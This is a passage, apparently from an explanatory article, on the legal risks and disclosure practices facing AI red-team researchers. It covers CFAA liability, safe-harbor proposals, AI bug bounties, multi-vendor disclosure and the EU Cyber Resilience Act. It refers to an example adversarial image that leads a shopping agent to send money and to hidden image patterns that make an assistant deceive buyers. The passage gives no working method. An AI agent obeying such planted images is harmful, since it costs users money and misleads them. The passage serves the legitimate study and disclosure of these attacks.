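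Under one reading of the *Van Buren* judgment, researchers who have permission to use a system do not violate the CFAA merely by breaking a rule about how they may use it. Albert and colleagues find passages that support a stricter reading, under which researchers could be liable for extracting information that a model's filters were meant to withhold. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) raises a separate risk under anti-fraud laws, because experiments on AI systems often involve feeding them false information. Experiments with adversarial images do this too, since the images are designed to be false information.

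The safest experiment uses an open model on the researcher's own computer. Testing a commercial agent with the researcher's own accounts and invented data adds some risk of a dispute with the company. If the researcher in the bicycle case had posted a test image on a real shopping site, strangers' agents could have read it and lost their owners' money, even if the researcher meant no harm.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), 23 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, as a suspension can end a project even without a lawsuit. More than 350 others signed a letter calling for similar protection. These promises would bind only the companies that make them and leave the CFAA unchanged, so Albert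 and colleagues want Congress to amend the statute to limit researchers' liability.

### Reporting a flaw that many companies share

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised a 90-day deadline for fixes. The practice is a professional custom, and neither US nor British law generally obliges researchers to follow it.

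Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The terms usually depend on what an attack achieves, not on whether it uses an image. OpenAI's first programme, launched in 2023, excluded problems with the content of a model's answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. In 2024, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests. Google's AI programme, launched in October 2025, covered "rogue actions", such as making an assistant change a victim's account, but not jailbreaks.

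The bicycle picture would probably qualify for a bounty under terms like Google's because it makes an agent move money, but a pattern that makes an assistant describe a cheap watch as an expensive one probably would not. Hidden patterns work much better for the second kind of deception, so bounty programmes may reward reports of the rarer attack but not the more practical one. Companies often revise these terms, and a researcher who tests outside them may lose any legal protection the programme offers.

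Coordinated disclosure works best when one company is responsible for the flaw and can fix it. A researcher who finds an image that works on several assistants may have to contact several model developers, the publisher of an open vision encoder and every company that has built an agent on any of their models. No public register lists which products use which encoder. A ninety-day disclosure deadline may allow enough time to add a check before payments, but probably not to retrain an encoder.

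Security organisations have dealt before with flaws that affect a whole way of building AI rather than a single product. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a notice from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, which warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would submit reports in a standard form, developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who sent them, and a shared body would pass each report to every company affected. For the bicycle picture, a useful report would state which models were tested, in what share of trials the agent sent money, and whether the researcher had tried the picture on other companies' agents. The shared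 body could then warn affected companies the researcher had never heard of. Because it would hold a valuable collection of working attacks, it would need strong security.

The EU has made part of this reporting compulsory for software makers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires them from 11 September 2026 to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The duty does not apply to researchers, or to flaws that nobody has exploited yet. If the company behind the shopping agent sold it in the EU as installed software, it might have to report the theft. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness to adversarial images, but regulators have not yet shown whether they will treat a weakness shared by every competing product as they would an ordinary bug.
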